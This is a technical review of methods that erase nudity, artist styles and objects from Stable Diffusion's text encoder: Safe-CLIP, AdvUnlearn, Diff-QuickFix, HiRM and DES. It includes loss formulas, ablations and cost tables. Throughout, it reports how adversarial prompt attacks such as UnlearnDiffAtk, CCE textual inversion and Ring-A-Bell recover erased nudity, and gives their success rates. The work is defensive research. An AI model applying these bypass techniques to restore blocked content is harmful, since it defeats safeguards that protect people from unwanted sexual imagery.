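Safe-CLIP beat the original CLIP on safe captions by 9.1 points, although the method is meant only to preserve this ability. The gain probably comes from fine-tuning on data similar to the test data. ViSU's safe half consists of COCO captions and photos, the preservation losses include a version of CLIP's own training objective, and the test uses another 5,000 images from COCO. The model fine-tuned on safe data alone improved even more, to 49.9%, which supports this explanation. Redirection lowered the score by 4.0 points relative to that model, which is the better baseline.

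The improvement is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of captions. When Poppi and colleagues generated images from web captions in LAION-400M, the CLIP score fell from 0.272 to 0.261, a larger drop than on COCO. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) later attributed losses in general ability to forcing each unsafe concept towards a single, predefined target.

With the two cosine terms removed, unsafe sentences still retrieved the safe photo about as often, but retrieval got worse for safe captions. This suggests that in retrieval, the contrastive loss accounts for most of the redirection, while the cosine terms mainly preserve performance on safe captions. The experiment removed both terms at once and did not test the resulting encoder in Stable Diffusion, where their role could be quite different.

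The last column also roughly tests the target condition. If an unsafe sentence received the embedding of its safe partner, it should retrieve the photo almost as often as the caption does, but the photo ranks first for 8.0% of unsafe sentences and 45.9% of captions. Part of the gap comes from the larger pool, where the matching unsafe picture can take first place. That one picture matters much less when any place in the top ten counts, yet the rates are still 46.9% and 81.8%. Safe-CLIP seems better at moving a sentence away from unsafe images than at moving it to the right safe one, as one would expect from pairs like the flowers and the morgue.

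### Does the training reach what the denoiser reads?

Safe-CLIP may train different vectors from the ones Stable Diffusion uses. The contrastive terms compare a sentence with a photo, which CLIP's image encoder represents as a single vector, so they require the pooled text output. The cosine terms use the same notation and presumably the same vector. If so, all four losses act on the pooled output, which CLIP computes from the end marker, and not on the token-level output that the denoiser in v1.4 uses. This is an inference from the formulas, and Poppi and colleagues do not discuss it.

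For the prompt "a naked woman on a beach", training changes the vector at "naked" as well as the pooled output, because all positions share the same weights. But no loss compares that word's vector with a safe one, so it could still contain enough information for the denoiser to draw nudity. Farashah and colleagues aligned token-level output in TEA because the information about a concept may sit in only part of a prompt. *Text-image Alignment for Diffusion-based Perception*, a 2023 study of diffusion models in computer vision, reports a related problem with averaged end-marker vectors. They suit similarity comparisons in CLIP's space, but they degraded the cross-attention maps in a diffusion model.

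Several findings make the problem look less serious. *SafeGuider* (2025) found that attention in the v1.4 encoder gathered information mainly at the end marker in every prompt tested. According to *STEDiff* (2026), a single end-marker vector is enough to generate an image similar to the one from the full set of vectors. The v1.4 tokenizer uses the end marker as padding, and *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) found that the vectors at the end marker and the padding positions form one cluster. In a short prompt, these make up most of the 77 vectors, so a loss on the pooled output may change many of them in a similar way.

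The drop from 26.2% to 3.6% on ViSU prompts shows that the training changes what the denoiser generates, at least for sentences like those in the training data. It's harder to say how much unsafe information remains at the word positions. One could test this by keeping Safe-CLIP's vectors at the words of an unsafe prompt, using vectors from a safe prompt at every other position, and counting the unsafe images.

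The same reasoning applies to the start marker and the empty prompt, which affect every image. No loss constrains the start marker's final vector, and the training captions do not include the empty prompt. FID on COCO rose only slightly, which suggests that neither omission did much harm to ordinary images in v1.4.

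## AdvUnlearn: training the encoder against adversarial prompts

Safe-CLIP was trained on unsafe sentences written like photo captions, but an attacker can type anything, including strings of fragments that no caption would contain. Erased models were vulnerable to such prompts. For example, ESD removes most nudity on ordinary prompts, but the white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk brought it back for 73.24% of test prompts.

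Zhang, Chen and colleagues responded with AdvUnlearn, a method that makes the attack part of the training (*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, NeurIPS 2024). They adapted adversarial training from image classification, where developers make a classifier more robust by training it on images altered to fool it.

### A search inside the training loop

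AdvUnlearn alternates between two problems. Let p be a prompt that names the concept, such as "nudity", and let a be an adversarial prompt close to it. With θ for the weights under training, the method solves

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{erase}}(\theta; a^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^* = \arg\min_{a \text{ near } p} L_{\text{attack}}(\theta; a).$$

The inner problem is to find, with the model's weights fixed, a prompt that makes it behave as the original model did on p. The outer problem is to update the weights, with that prompt fixed, so that the prompt no longer has this effect. The next search starts from a random point because the last prompt was found for the old weights. Training repeats these steps 1,000 times.

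The search adjusts numerical input vectors instead of choosing words, so its result need not correspond to any text. The standard version places these vectors in front of the concept's name, and models trained with it had an attack success rate (ASR) of 21.13%. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the name with the vectors, which gave an ASR of 36.63%, and adding them to the name's own vectors, which gave 45.07%.

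### How the error reaches the encoder

The outer problem uses ESD's loss. When the encoder is the part under training, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta; p) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon(z_t, \tau_\theta(p)) - T\big\|^2, \qquad T = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon(z_t,\tau(p)) - \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\right].$$

AdvUnlearn computes the target T from the original model, as ESD does. It sets η to 1, so T simplifies to 2ε(z_t, ∅) − ε(z_t, τ(p)). Suppose the original denoiser predicts 0.5 for one number in the image grid with the prompt "nudity" and 0.2 with no prompt. The target is then −0.1. The target and the "nudity" prediction are both 0.3 away from the no-prompt prediction, on opposite sides.

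The denoiser's weights stay fixed, but its output still depends on the embedding, and backpropagation can follow that dependence. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{ESD}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[J_\tau^{\top} J_\epsilon^{\top}\big(\epsilon(z_t,\tau_\theta(p)) - T\big)\right].$$

The bracket on the right is the error in the predicted noise, which consists of 16,384 numbers. J_ε describes how the prediction changes with each of the 59,136 numbers in the embedding, and it carries the error back through the U-Net to the embedding. J_τ describes how the embedding changes with the encoder's weights, and it carries the error on to those weights, which are the only thing the optimiser changes.

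Unlike the loss in few-shot unlearning, this loss cannot fall below zero. Its advantage over Safe-CLIP's is that it acts on the vectors the denoiser uses, so if the padding positions contain enough information to draw a nude figure, the error reaches them too. Its drawback, shared with few-shot unlearning, is that every update has to run the U-Net.

### The first attempt damaged ordinary images

Zhang and colleagues first combined ESD directly with adversarial prompts, training the denoiser as ESD does. On nudity, ASR fell from 73.24% to 43.48%, but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48. The unmodified model has an FID of 16.70, so the damage to ordinary images, measured by the increase in FID, grew from about 1.5 points to almost 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ESD's loss concentrates on removing the concept and does nothing to preserve other images when adversarial prompts are added to training.

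(Nearly all the nudity percentages for v1.4 are multiples of 1/142, so the test set probably has 142 prompts, and one prompt is worth 0.7 points. The figure of 43.48% is an exception and may come from a slightly different set.)

### The retain set

Their remedy was a preservation loss. For each update they draw five harmless prompts r from a retain set R and penalise any change in the noise that the model predicts for them:

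$$L_{\text{erase}}(\theta; a^*) = L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta; a^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r \in R}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, r) - \epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t, r)\big\|^2.$$

The retain set has 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" plus an object class from an image dataset, such as ImageNet or COCO. A large language model first removes any prompt related to the erased concept. For an object, it checks only for the object's name and synonyms. For nudity, it also checks for prompts that might lead to nudity without mentioning it, such as those that emphasise attractive clothing.

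This choice of prompts matters a lot. With the encoder under training and the same number of prompts in each set, the results on nudity were:

| Source of retain prompts | Language model filter | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | yes | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | no | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

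Filtering the COCO prompts cut ASR by almost half, presumably because training on some of the unfiltered prompts preserved part of what the other loss was meant to remove. It's less clear why COCO did so much better than ImageNet, since the gap remains after filtering.

The retain prompts partly protect the start marker, but no term in the loss directly covers the empty prompt. The loss also compares predicted noise instead of embeddings, so an embedding can change without penalty in any direction that doesn't affect the output of v1.4's denoiser. The same change might affect the output of a different denoiser.

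When Zhang and colleagues added the retain term to their denoiser version, FID recovered from 26.48 to 19.88, but ASR rose from 43.48% to 64.79%, which undid most of the gain in robustness. Attacks succeeded on only about 12 fewer of the 142 prompts than they did against plain ESD.

### The same training on the denoiser and on the encoder

The next experiment is the most important one for encoder methods. Zhang and colleagues applied ESD and AdvUnlearn to each part of the model in turn, again to erase nudity:

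| Method | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion v1.4) | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Moving AdvUnlearn's training to the text encoder cut the attack success rate (ASR) by about two thirds and slightly improved FID. This is strong evidence that the encoder is the better place for adversarial training, at least for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4.

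This result is weaker evidence for adversarial training itself. Plain ESD on the encoder used no adversarial prompts and still had a much lower ASR. However, its FID of 59.10 means that ordinary images were badly damaged, and a model that produces poor images can pass an attack test for that reason alone. AdvUnlearn added both adversarial prompts and a retain term. Training the encoder with the retain term and only ordinary prompts for the concept would separate their effects, but the published comparisons don't include this.

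A faster variant of AdvUnlearn provides some indirect evidence that the attack used in training helps. It takes one search step per update instead of 30, and its ASR was 28.87%, which is about 11 more successful prompts than with the full version. Its FID was also slightly worse, at 19.92. A more thorough search therefore improves the result, but it is unknown how much of the drop in ASR from 64.79% to 21.13% would have happened without any search.

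The weight γ balances erasure against preservation. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 increased ASR from 13.18% to 36.63% and the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects. The test prompts that produced the headline figure seem to be the same ones they used to compare values of γ, retain sets and ways of placing the adversarial vectors, so that figure may be a little optimistic.

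### Why the encoder works better

Zhang and colleagues cite three points as reasons to train the text encoder: its small size, the chance of reusing it, and earlier research that traced visual attributes to a small part of it.

Another possible reason is that every typed prompt passes through the encoder, so retraining it can block many ways of prompting for nudity at once. If only the denoiser changes, an attacker can still use any embedding the original encoder can produce, and the denoiser has to respond safely to all of them. Harmless prompts pass through the same encoder weights, which would also explain the damage from plain ESD.

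The earlier research had located those attributes in the encoder's first layer, which suggested that retraining this layer might be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training only the first few layers:

| Layers trained, counted from the input | ASR on nudity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.54% | 0.306 |
| 2 | 58.45% | 0.303 |
| 3 | 40.14% | 0.300 |
| 4 | 40.85% | 0.298 |
| 5 | 33.80% | 0.298 |
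| 9 | 23.94% | 0.290 |
| 12 | 21.13% | 0.290 |

Training one layer was hardly better than ordinary ESD on the denoiser. The first five layers gave most of the improvement, and the last three changed the result by only about four prompts. For styles and objects, however, training the first layer alone gave satisfactory results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nudity is harder to erase robustly, and note that the earlier research did not involve attacks.

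The experiment always started from the first layer, so it can't show whether the later layers alone would have been enough. Its results also apply only to this loss. With a suitable loss, training one layer may be enough to erase nudity. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, later trained only the first layer, with a different loss and no retain set. They report an ASR of 19% to 23% under UnlearnDiffAtk, though the unmodified model starts at 78.17% in their tests, not 100%.

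### Results on nudity, Van Gogh and objects

For the final tests, Zhang and colleagues erased one concept at a time. They used NudeNet to detect nudity, a classifier trained on paintings to detect Van Gogh's style, and an ImageNet classifier to detect objects. GPT-4 wrote 50 test prompts for each object, so each prompt accounts for two percentage points of an object's score. The researchers computed FID by comparing images generated from 10,000 COCO captions with real photographs.

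The ESD column and the first AdvUnlearn column below give ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk. The next column gives ASR under CCE, an attack that uses textual inversion to learn a new input vector for the erased concept from pictures of it.

| Erased concept | ESD, ASR | AdvUnlearn, ASR | AdvUnlearn, ASR under CCE | ESD, FID | AdvUnlearn, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24% | 21.13% | 39.44% | 18.18 | 19.34 |
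| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 2% | 28% | 18.71 | 16.96 |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 36% | 20.95 | 18.06 |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 48% | 21.40 | 17.78 |
| Tench | 48% | 4% | 24% | 18.12 | 17.26 |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 44% | 24.81 | 17.92 |

AdvUnlearn beat ESD on both robustness and FID when erasing Van Gogh and all four objects. With Van Gogh erased, the CLIP score was 0.308, close to the original 0.311. AdvUnlearn was less successful with nudity, where about one attack in five still worked, FID was slightly worse than ESD's, and the CLIP score fell to 0.290.

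The denoiser method SalUn had a lower ASR on nudity than AdvUnlearn, at 11.27%, but its FID was 33.62. Two other denoiser methods, ScissorHands and EraseDiff, had ASRs of 7.04% and 2.11% but FIDs of 128.53 and 233.31. Their sample images looked much the same whatever the prompt, so their low ASRs are little evidence of successful erasure.

The robustness carries over to attacks not used in training. P4D, which uses the same attack loss as AdvUnlearn's inner search, succeeded on 19.72% of the nudity prompts, only two prompts fewer than UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses a different loss. Two other attacks that search for text prompts succeeded less often, on 3.52% and 5.63% of the prompts.

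CCE is a more serious problem, succeeding on 24% to 48% of prompts. For garbage trucks, its success rate was more than five times that of UnlearnDiffAtk. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to CCE's larger search space, which includes all vectors rather than just those that correspond to words. Anyone with the model's weights can supply such vectors, but not a user who can only type prompts. *Distorting Embedding Space for Safety* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) reports a CCE success rate of only 6.15% against AdvUnlearn on nudity, but its version of the attack was evidently much weaker, since it succeeded only 35.13% of the time even against unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.5.

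ESD's loss doesn't specify a replacement for the erased concept. In the sample pictures, AdvUnlearn's encoder dropped the concept and kept the rest of the prompt. "Garbage truck in a parking lot" gave a parking lot, and "parachute in a desert landscape" gave a desert. With tench, a fish, erased, "baby tench in a pond" gave a human baby in a pond. This is a more selective result than Clipout's, where faces went missing, although it rests on a handful of pictures.

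Results on unrelated prompts call for the same caution. Zhang and colleagues show good pictures of a toilet, a Picasso-style portrait and a cassette player, none of which were in the retain set. But Ahn and Jung found that the nudity-erased encoder lowered the CLIP score from 26.46 to 23.82, and in one of their examples the image left out the bathroom mentioned in the prompt.

### The cost of training

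Each of the 1,000 updates took 78.57 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, or about 22 hours in total. The one-step variant took 12.13 seconds per update, or about 3.4 hours in total. If each search step takes the same time, the search accounts for about 69 of the 78.57 seconds, and a run without it would still take nearly three hours.

Farashah and colleagues' 2026 comparison reports that AdvUnlearn takes about 15 hours, which is reasonably consistent since the time depends on the GPU. The table gives their figures, along with Fuchi and Takagi's own figure for few-shot unlearning. SPM adds small adapters to the denoiser, SAFREE adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation, and DES is Ahn and Jung's encoder method.

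| Method | What it changes | Training time | Generation time, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | about 15 hours | 1× |
| DES | text encoder | about 90 seconds | 1× |
| Few-shot unlearning | text encoder | 7 to 8 seconds | 1× |
| TEA | text encoder | about 5 seconds | 1× |
| SPM | denoiser | about 1.2 hours | about 1.05× |
| ESD | denoiser | about 0.7 hours | 1× |
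| GLoCE | denoiser | about 120 seconds | about 1.2× |
| UCE | denoiser | about 2 seconds | 1× |
| SLD | guidance during generation | none | about 1.5× |
| SAFREE | embedding during generation | none | about 1.5× |

The methods may not have run on the same hardware, so small differences in the table mean little. But the gap between AdvUnlearn and the other encoder methods is far too large to be due to hardware. AdvUnlearn takes 15 hours, about 600 times as long as DES and more than 10,000 times as long as TEA.

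Fifteen hours of training on one GPU is trivial for a company that erases nudity once and then serves millions of images. The training time matters more to someone who needs a separate encoder for each of many artists, or who wants to tune the method. Testing seven values of γ, as Zhang and colleagues did, would take more than four days at that rate.

DES and TEA avoid most of this computation by computing their losses on the encoder's output, without running the denoiser during training. This also saves memory. Lee and colleagues measured 16.30 GB for ESD, which trains the U-Net, and 1.60 GB for their own method, which needs only the encoder.

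## Diff-QuickFix and HiRM: changing only the encoder's first layer

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of Stable Diffusion's text encoder that determines what appears in the image. They disrupted a concept's name in a prompt, then repaired the encoder one layer at a time. Only the repair to the first self-attention layer reliably brought the concept back.

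Two erasure methods build on this finding. Diff-QuickFix, from the same paper, uses a formula to rewrite a single matrix in that layer. HiRM (High-Level Representation Misdirection), which Lee, Kim and Hwang published in 2026, trains the layer and the MLP that follows it, but measures success at the encoder's output.

### Repairing the encoder one layer at a time

The encoder has 12 blocks, which the AdvUnlearn experiments counted as layers. Each block has a self-attention layer followed by an MLP, so there are 24 places to test. Take the prompt "airplane in the style of van gogh". The experiment runs the encoder three times:

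1. The clean run encodes the prompt normally and stores every layer's activations.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the input vectors for "van gogh", and the image loses the style.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one but copies in the stored activation of a single layer at a single position.

If the style returns in the third image, that layer at that position was enough to restore it. Basu and colleagues ran this test with 1,344 captions about objects, styles, colours and actions. They computed each image's CLIP score with the original caption and applied a threshold set from human judgements on a small sample.

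For all four attributes, the layer that worked was the text encoder's first self-attention layer, at the last token of the name ("gogh" in this example). In the denoiser, the layers that mattered were spread across the U-Net and differed between attributes.

This is good evidence that a repair in the first layer is sufficient, but weaker evidence that the encoder stores its knowledge of Van Gogh there. Under causal attention, the positions after "gogh", including the padding, receive information from it in every block. A repair in the first block comes before most of that information has spread, but by the sixth block the later positions already contain the noise. An early layer would therefore have an advantage even if the knowledge were spread over many layers.

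In few-shot unlearning experiments, Fuchi and Takagi erased Snoopy by training only the text encoder's MLPs, but failed when they trained only its first self-attention layer. Diff-QuickFix shows that changing this layer can erase concepts, but so can changing other parts of the encoder.

### A formula that turns Van Gogh into a painting

At each position, a self-attention layer computes a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. A matrix called W_out then converts this mixture into the layer's output. Diff-QuickFix changes only the first layer's W_out, which has 589,824 numbers, or about 0.5% of the encoder's parameters.

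The user supplies pairs of captions, such as "Van Gogh" and "painting". For pair i, let k_i be the mixture at the last token of the original name, and v_i the output that the original matrix W′ gives for the replacement. The new matrix W should turn k_i into v_i while staying close to W′:

$$\min_W \; \sum_i \|W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W'\|^2.$$

Because this expression is quadratic in W, it has an exact solution, and no training is necessary:

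$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

With a single pair, it simplifies to

$$W = W' + \frac{(v - W'k)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda + \|k\|^2}.$$

If ‖k‖² is nine times λ, the output for "Van Gogh" moves 90% of the way to the output for "painting". The output for any other mixture x shifts in the same direction, by an amount proportional to x's dot product with k, so it stays the same if x is perpendicular to k. If the dot product is half of ‖k‖², the output shifts by half as much as Van Gogh's, even if x has nothing to do with him. The edit's selectivity therefore depends on how distinct the first layer's vectors are.

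The edit takes less than a second and seems selective enough for styles and objects. When Basu and colleagues removed one concept, CLIP scores for nine others barely changed. Removing R2D2 turned it into a generic robot. Removing 50 artists at once lowered the CLIP score between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. The same formula can update facts. After an edit to "the President of the United States", the score for Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29 and the score for Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23.

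Applying the formula to any of the other 11 self-attention layers did not erase the concepts. The first layer was also the right one to edit in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

The edit worked for most paraphrases and for the misspelling "van gog", but "Starry night painting" still produced Van Gogh's style. Similarly, mapping the Eiffel Tower to the Taj Mahal did not remove the tower from pictures of Parisian scenery. The formula uses only the vectors for the chosen names, so it is not designed to change what the model draws for "Starry night" or "Paris".

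### Why the first block is a poor place to define nudity

Lee and colleagues tested Diff-QuickFix on nudity with 931 prompts from I2P. It cut the number of images with detected nudity from 231 (24.81%) to 66 (7.09%). But on 1,000 ordinary COCO captions, the CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.273, a much larger drop than any reported for AdvUnlearn.

They then tried a stronger intervention in the same place, adapted from a method for removing dangerous knowledge from language models. The method pushes selected internal activations towards random vectors. When they applied it to the output of the encoder's first MLP, only seven images (0.75%) had detected nudity. But the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell to 0.187, meaning that the images largely no longer matched their prompts.

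Lee and colleagues explain the damage by citing *Diffusion Lens*, a 2024 study of what the intermediate layers of text encoders represent. According to the study, early layers produce a "bag of concepts" that contains parts of objects and styles but not the right relationships between them, and the complete meaning of a prompt emerges only in the later layers.

For example, after the first block, the vector at "woman" in "a naked woman on a beach" has been through only one round of attention. It can contain some information about "naked", but most of it probably concerns women in general, and the encoder needs the same information for "a woman reading a newspaper". The 11 later blocks were also trained to work with the kind of vectors that the original first block produced. If training distorts those vectors to suppress nudity, the later blocks receive input unlike what they were trained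 on for many kinds of prompts.

### Train the first block, measure the last

HiRM keeps the changes in the first block but defines the goal in the last one. A training step has four parts:

1. Encode a short prompt that names the concept, such as "Van Gogh".
2. At each of the 77 positions, compare the last block's vector with a target vector.
3. Send the error back through the 11 frozen blocks to the first.
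4. Update the first block's weights, which number about 7 million, or 6% of the encoder.

Because the later blocks are frozen, training has to find a change to the first block that they turn into the desired final vectors, rather than overwrite the last block's vectors directly. This should favour changes specific to the concept, although nothing guarantees it.

The two versions of HiRM differ in their targets. HiRM-R draws a random direction r_t, a vector of length 1, for each position t:

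$$L_{\text{R}} = \frac{1}{77}\sum_{t} \|h_t - c\,r_t\|^2.$$

Here h_t is the vector in the last block and c sets the length of the target, which is 500 in the main experiments. HiRM-S instead uses the vectors s_t that belong to a replacement prompt, such as "painting":

$$L_{\text{S}} = \frac{1}{77}\sum_{t} \|h_t - c\,s_t\|^2, \qquad c = 1.$$

In practice, Lee and colleagues take h_t from the output of W_out in the last block's self-attention layer, before that block's MLP. Both losses have a minimum of zero, which gives training a natural end point. Training takes about 1.2 seconds and uses no images, denoiser or retain set.

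Nudity has no obvious broader category to serve as a replacement. HiRM-S therefore builds a target by subtraction, borrowing a technique from the Ring-A-Bell attack. It encodes pairs of prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", and uses their difference to estimate a nudity vector v_t at each position. The target is then

$$s_t = z_t - v_t,$$

where z_t is the vector for a prompt about nudity. Ring-A-Bell uses the nudity vector to find prompts that bring nudity back, whereas HiRM-S uses it to describe the same prompt with the nudity taken out. The training prompt for both versions is a single list of nine terms, including "naked", "topless" and "buttocks".

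### What happens at the other positions

The loss covers mostly positions without words. If "Van" and "Gogh" count as one token each, the start marker and the name fill three positions, and the end marker and padding fill the other 74. HiRM therefore acts directly on the padding, where information about a style can persist.

The start marker may be a problem for HiRM-R. Its vector is the same in every prompt, including the empty one, but the loss pulls it towards a random target along with the prompt's other vectors. HiRM-S avoids this conflict because its replacement prompt begins with the same marker, so the target at that position is the original vector. The same is true of the nudity target, because both prompts in each pair begin with the marker and their difference there is zero. In effect, HiRM-S has a small preservation loss for the one vector that every image depends on, which may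 partly explain why it damaged ordinary images less than HiRM-R did.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HiRM may suppress information unrelated to the concept because it treats every position as equally important. They suggest weighting the positions in future versions.

### Styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas

For styles and objects, Lee and colleagues used the benchmark from *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), which combines 60 painting styles with 20 kinds of object. The procedure first fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the benchmark's images and trains a classifier to recognise each style and object. It then erases one concept and generates images from prompts such as "A Dogs image in Van Gogh style". The evaluation covers 51 of the styles and all 20 objects.

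The "Erased" column in the table gives the share of images for the target concept that the classifier no longer labels as that concept. The other columns give the classifier's accuracy on images that should not have changed. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
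| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Diff-QuickFix | 96.4% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| HiRM-R | 95.5% | 89.3% | 97.9% | 93.2% | 98.2% | 92.6% |
| HiRM-S | 96.2% | 92.7% | 97.8% | 96.2% | 97.8% | 96.9% |

(The "Objects kept" and "Styles kept" figures follow from Lee and colleagues' averages of the three scores. Their text says that Diff-QuickFix beats HiRM-R at keeping objects when it erases a style, the reverse of the order here, so that gap of less than a point is best ignored.)

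The encoder methods did far better than ESD at preserving other concepts, especially after erasing an object. But the table gives little reason to prefer HiRM to Diff-QuickFix, which was slightly better than HiRM-S on styles and slightly worse on objects. HiRM-R was worse than both at preserving other styles, as one might expect from a random target.

The prompts are easy in one respect, since they always name the concept. The "erased" score also doesn't show what replaced the concept, because a ruined image counts as a success if the classifier assigns it to another class. The object results don't test the idea of moving to a broader concept either. One of the replacements was "Elephant", which is not a broader category for dogs or sandwiches and is not among the 20 objects.

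A separate analysis suggests that the change is quite specific to the erased style. After HiRM erased Van Gogh, Lee and colleagues compared the 50 most active neurons for each of the 51 styles with those in the original encoder. For Van Gogh, the overlap was 0.09 in the first block and 0.14 in the last, but it stayed high for the other styles.

Erasing several concepts at once is harder. Lee and colleagues trained a separate LoRA update for each of six styles and averaged the updates. The resulting encoder erased 88.3% of the target images and kept 98.8% accuracy on objects, but accuracy on the remaining styles fell to 65.6%. They attribute this drop to the simple averaging and expect a better way of combining updates to help. Diff-QuickFix can erase several concepts more easily because its formula accepts many pairs at once.

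### Nudity in Stable Diffusion v1.4

The evidence for HiRM comes mainly from tests on nudity. The first five rows of the table give the share of prompts for which NudeNet, with a threshold of 0.45, detected nudity. The two versions of Ring-A-Bell use attack prompts of different lengths. FID and CLIP score are computed on 10,000 COCO captions.

| Test | Original model | ESD | Diff-QuickFix | HiRM-R | HiRM-S |
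|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, all prompts | 17.80% | 3.78% | 2.02% | 0.96% | 0.66% |
| Ring-A-Bell, short | 95.79% | 78.95% | 6.32% | 0.00% | 1.05% |
| Ring-A-Bell, long | 89.47% | 74.74% | 5.26% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MMA | 67.90% | 57.40% | 21.20% | 8.00% | 3.30% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 78.17% | 74.65% | 53.52% | 22.54% | 19.01% |
| FID | – | 3.91 | 6.96 | 8.05 | 6.75 |
| CLIP score | 0.315 | 0.313 | 0.289 | 0.304 | 0.306 |

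Both versions of HiRM removed more nudity than Diff-QuickFix on every test. The largest difference was under UnlearnDiffAtk, the white-box attack, which succeeded on 76 of 142 prompts against Diff-QuickFix and 27 against HiRM-S. Diff-QuickFix did nearly as well as HiRM on I2P, so testing with ordinary prompts alone would have missed most of its weakness.

HiRM-S's target comes from the same technique as the Ring-A-Bell attack. This overlap probably gives HiRM-S little advantage on Ring-A-Bell prompts, because HiRM-R, which uses random targets, did equally well on them.

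The effect on ordinary images is less clear. HiRM-R did less damage than Diff-QuickFix by CLIP score but slightly more by FID. FID here probably measures change from the original model's images, since that model has no FID score. HiRM-S did better than Diff-QuickFix on both measures, though only slightly on FID. ESD changed ordinary images the least but offered almost no protection against attacks.

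Lee and colleagues also used a vision-language model to rate the safety of the Ring-A-Bell images from 1 to 5, in case NudeNet had missed unsafe content. HiRM-R had the highest average of the 13 models tested, at 4.88, compared with 4.54 for Diff-QuickFix and 1.18 for the original model. An unrecognisable image would also be rated safe, so these ratings are weak evidence of image quality. But in one published example, the vision-language model described a person in a light purple swimsuit sitting in water, so at least that image had a plausible subject.

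HiRM-S trains for about a second without adversarial prompts, yet it is roughly as robust on nudity as AdvUnlearn, even allowing for the lower starting rate in these tests. AdvUnlearn was far less robust when it trained only the first layer, so the choice of loss seems to matter more than the number of layers.

Lee and colleagues present HiRM as a "safety patch" that also works in Flux and in LoRA variants of Stable Diffusion and can be combined with denoiser erasure.

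### Does the target have to be in the last block?

To test their central idea, Lee and colleagues moved HiRM-R's target to different blocks while still training only the first. Within each block, they placed the target at the output of either the self-attention layer or the MLP. Each cell below gives the share of images with detected nudity on the 931 I2P prompts, followed by the CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions. The original model scores 24.81% and 0.310.

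| Block with the target | Self-attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (last) | 2.47%, 0.301 | 13.10%, 0.300 |
| 11 | 3.54%, 0.295 | 4.83%, 0.296 |
| 10 | 4.40%, 0.301 | 11.60%, 0.300 |
| 4 | 3.76%, 0.275 | 2.26%, 0.228 |
| 3 | 1.72%, 0.272 | 0.86%, 0.180 |
| 2 | 3.65%, 0.258 | 0.32%, 0.187 |
| 1 | not tested | 0.75%, 0.187 |

Targets in the last three blocks lowered the CLIP score by at most 0.015, while targets in the first four lowered it by 0.035 to 0.130. This supports the view that early representations are too widely shared to serve as targets.

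The evidence for choosing the last block's self-attention output specifically is weaker. Repeating that setting with five random seeds gave detection rates from 2.04% to 3.33%, so its 1.07-point lead over the same output in block 11 is about as large as the variation between runs. Varying the target length c from 300 to 700 also made little difference, with detection rates between 1.18% and 2.47%.

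The 13.10% for the MLP output in block 12 is more puzzling. Using this output as the target left more than five times as much nudity as using the self-attention output, even though the MLP output comes later and is closer to what the denoiser receives, so it should represent the finished meaning at least as well. Depth alone therefore doesn't explain why HiRM works. The two outputs may differ in scale, so a target length that suits one could be wrong for the other, but the experiment doesn't show whether this is the cause.

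The comparison also doesn't test HiRM's choice of layer, because every run trained the first block. Training block 6 or block 12 towards the same final target would show whether the layer that Basu and colleagues identified is the best one to change.

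## DES: moving unsafe prompts to distant safe embeddings

HiRM-S builds its nudity target by subtracting a nudity direction from the embedding of an unsafe prompt. DES (Distorting Embedding Space) also subtracts a nudity direction, but it starts from the embedding of a safe prompt that resembles the unsafe one as little as possible. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (NeurIPS 2025), assumed that moving unsafe embeddings farther would make the encoder more robust to attack.

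DES trains the whole encoder on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the sexual category of CoPro, a public dataset. Training makes two passes over the data, or about 108 updates at a batch size of 128, and takes about 90 seconds on A100 hardware.

### Building the targets

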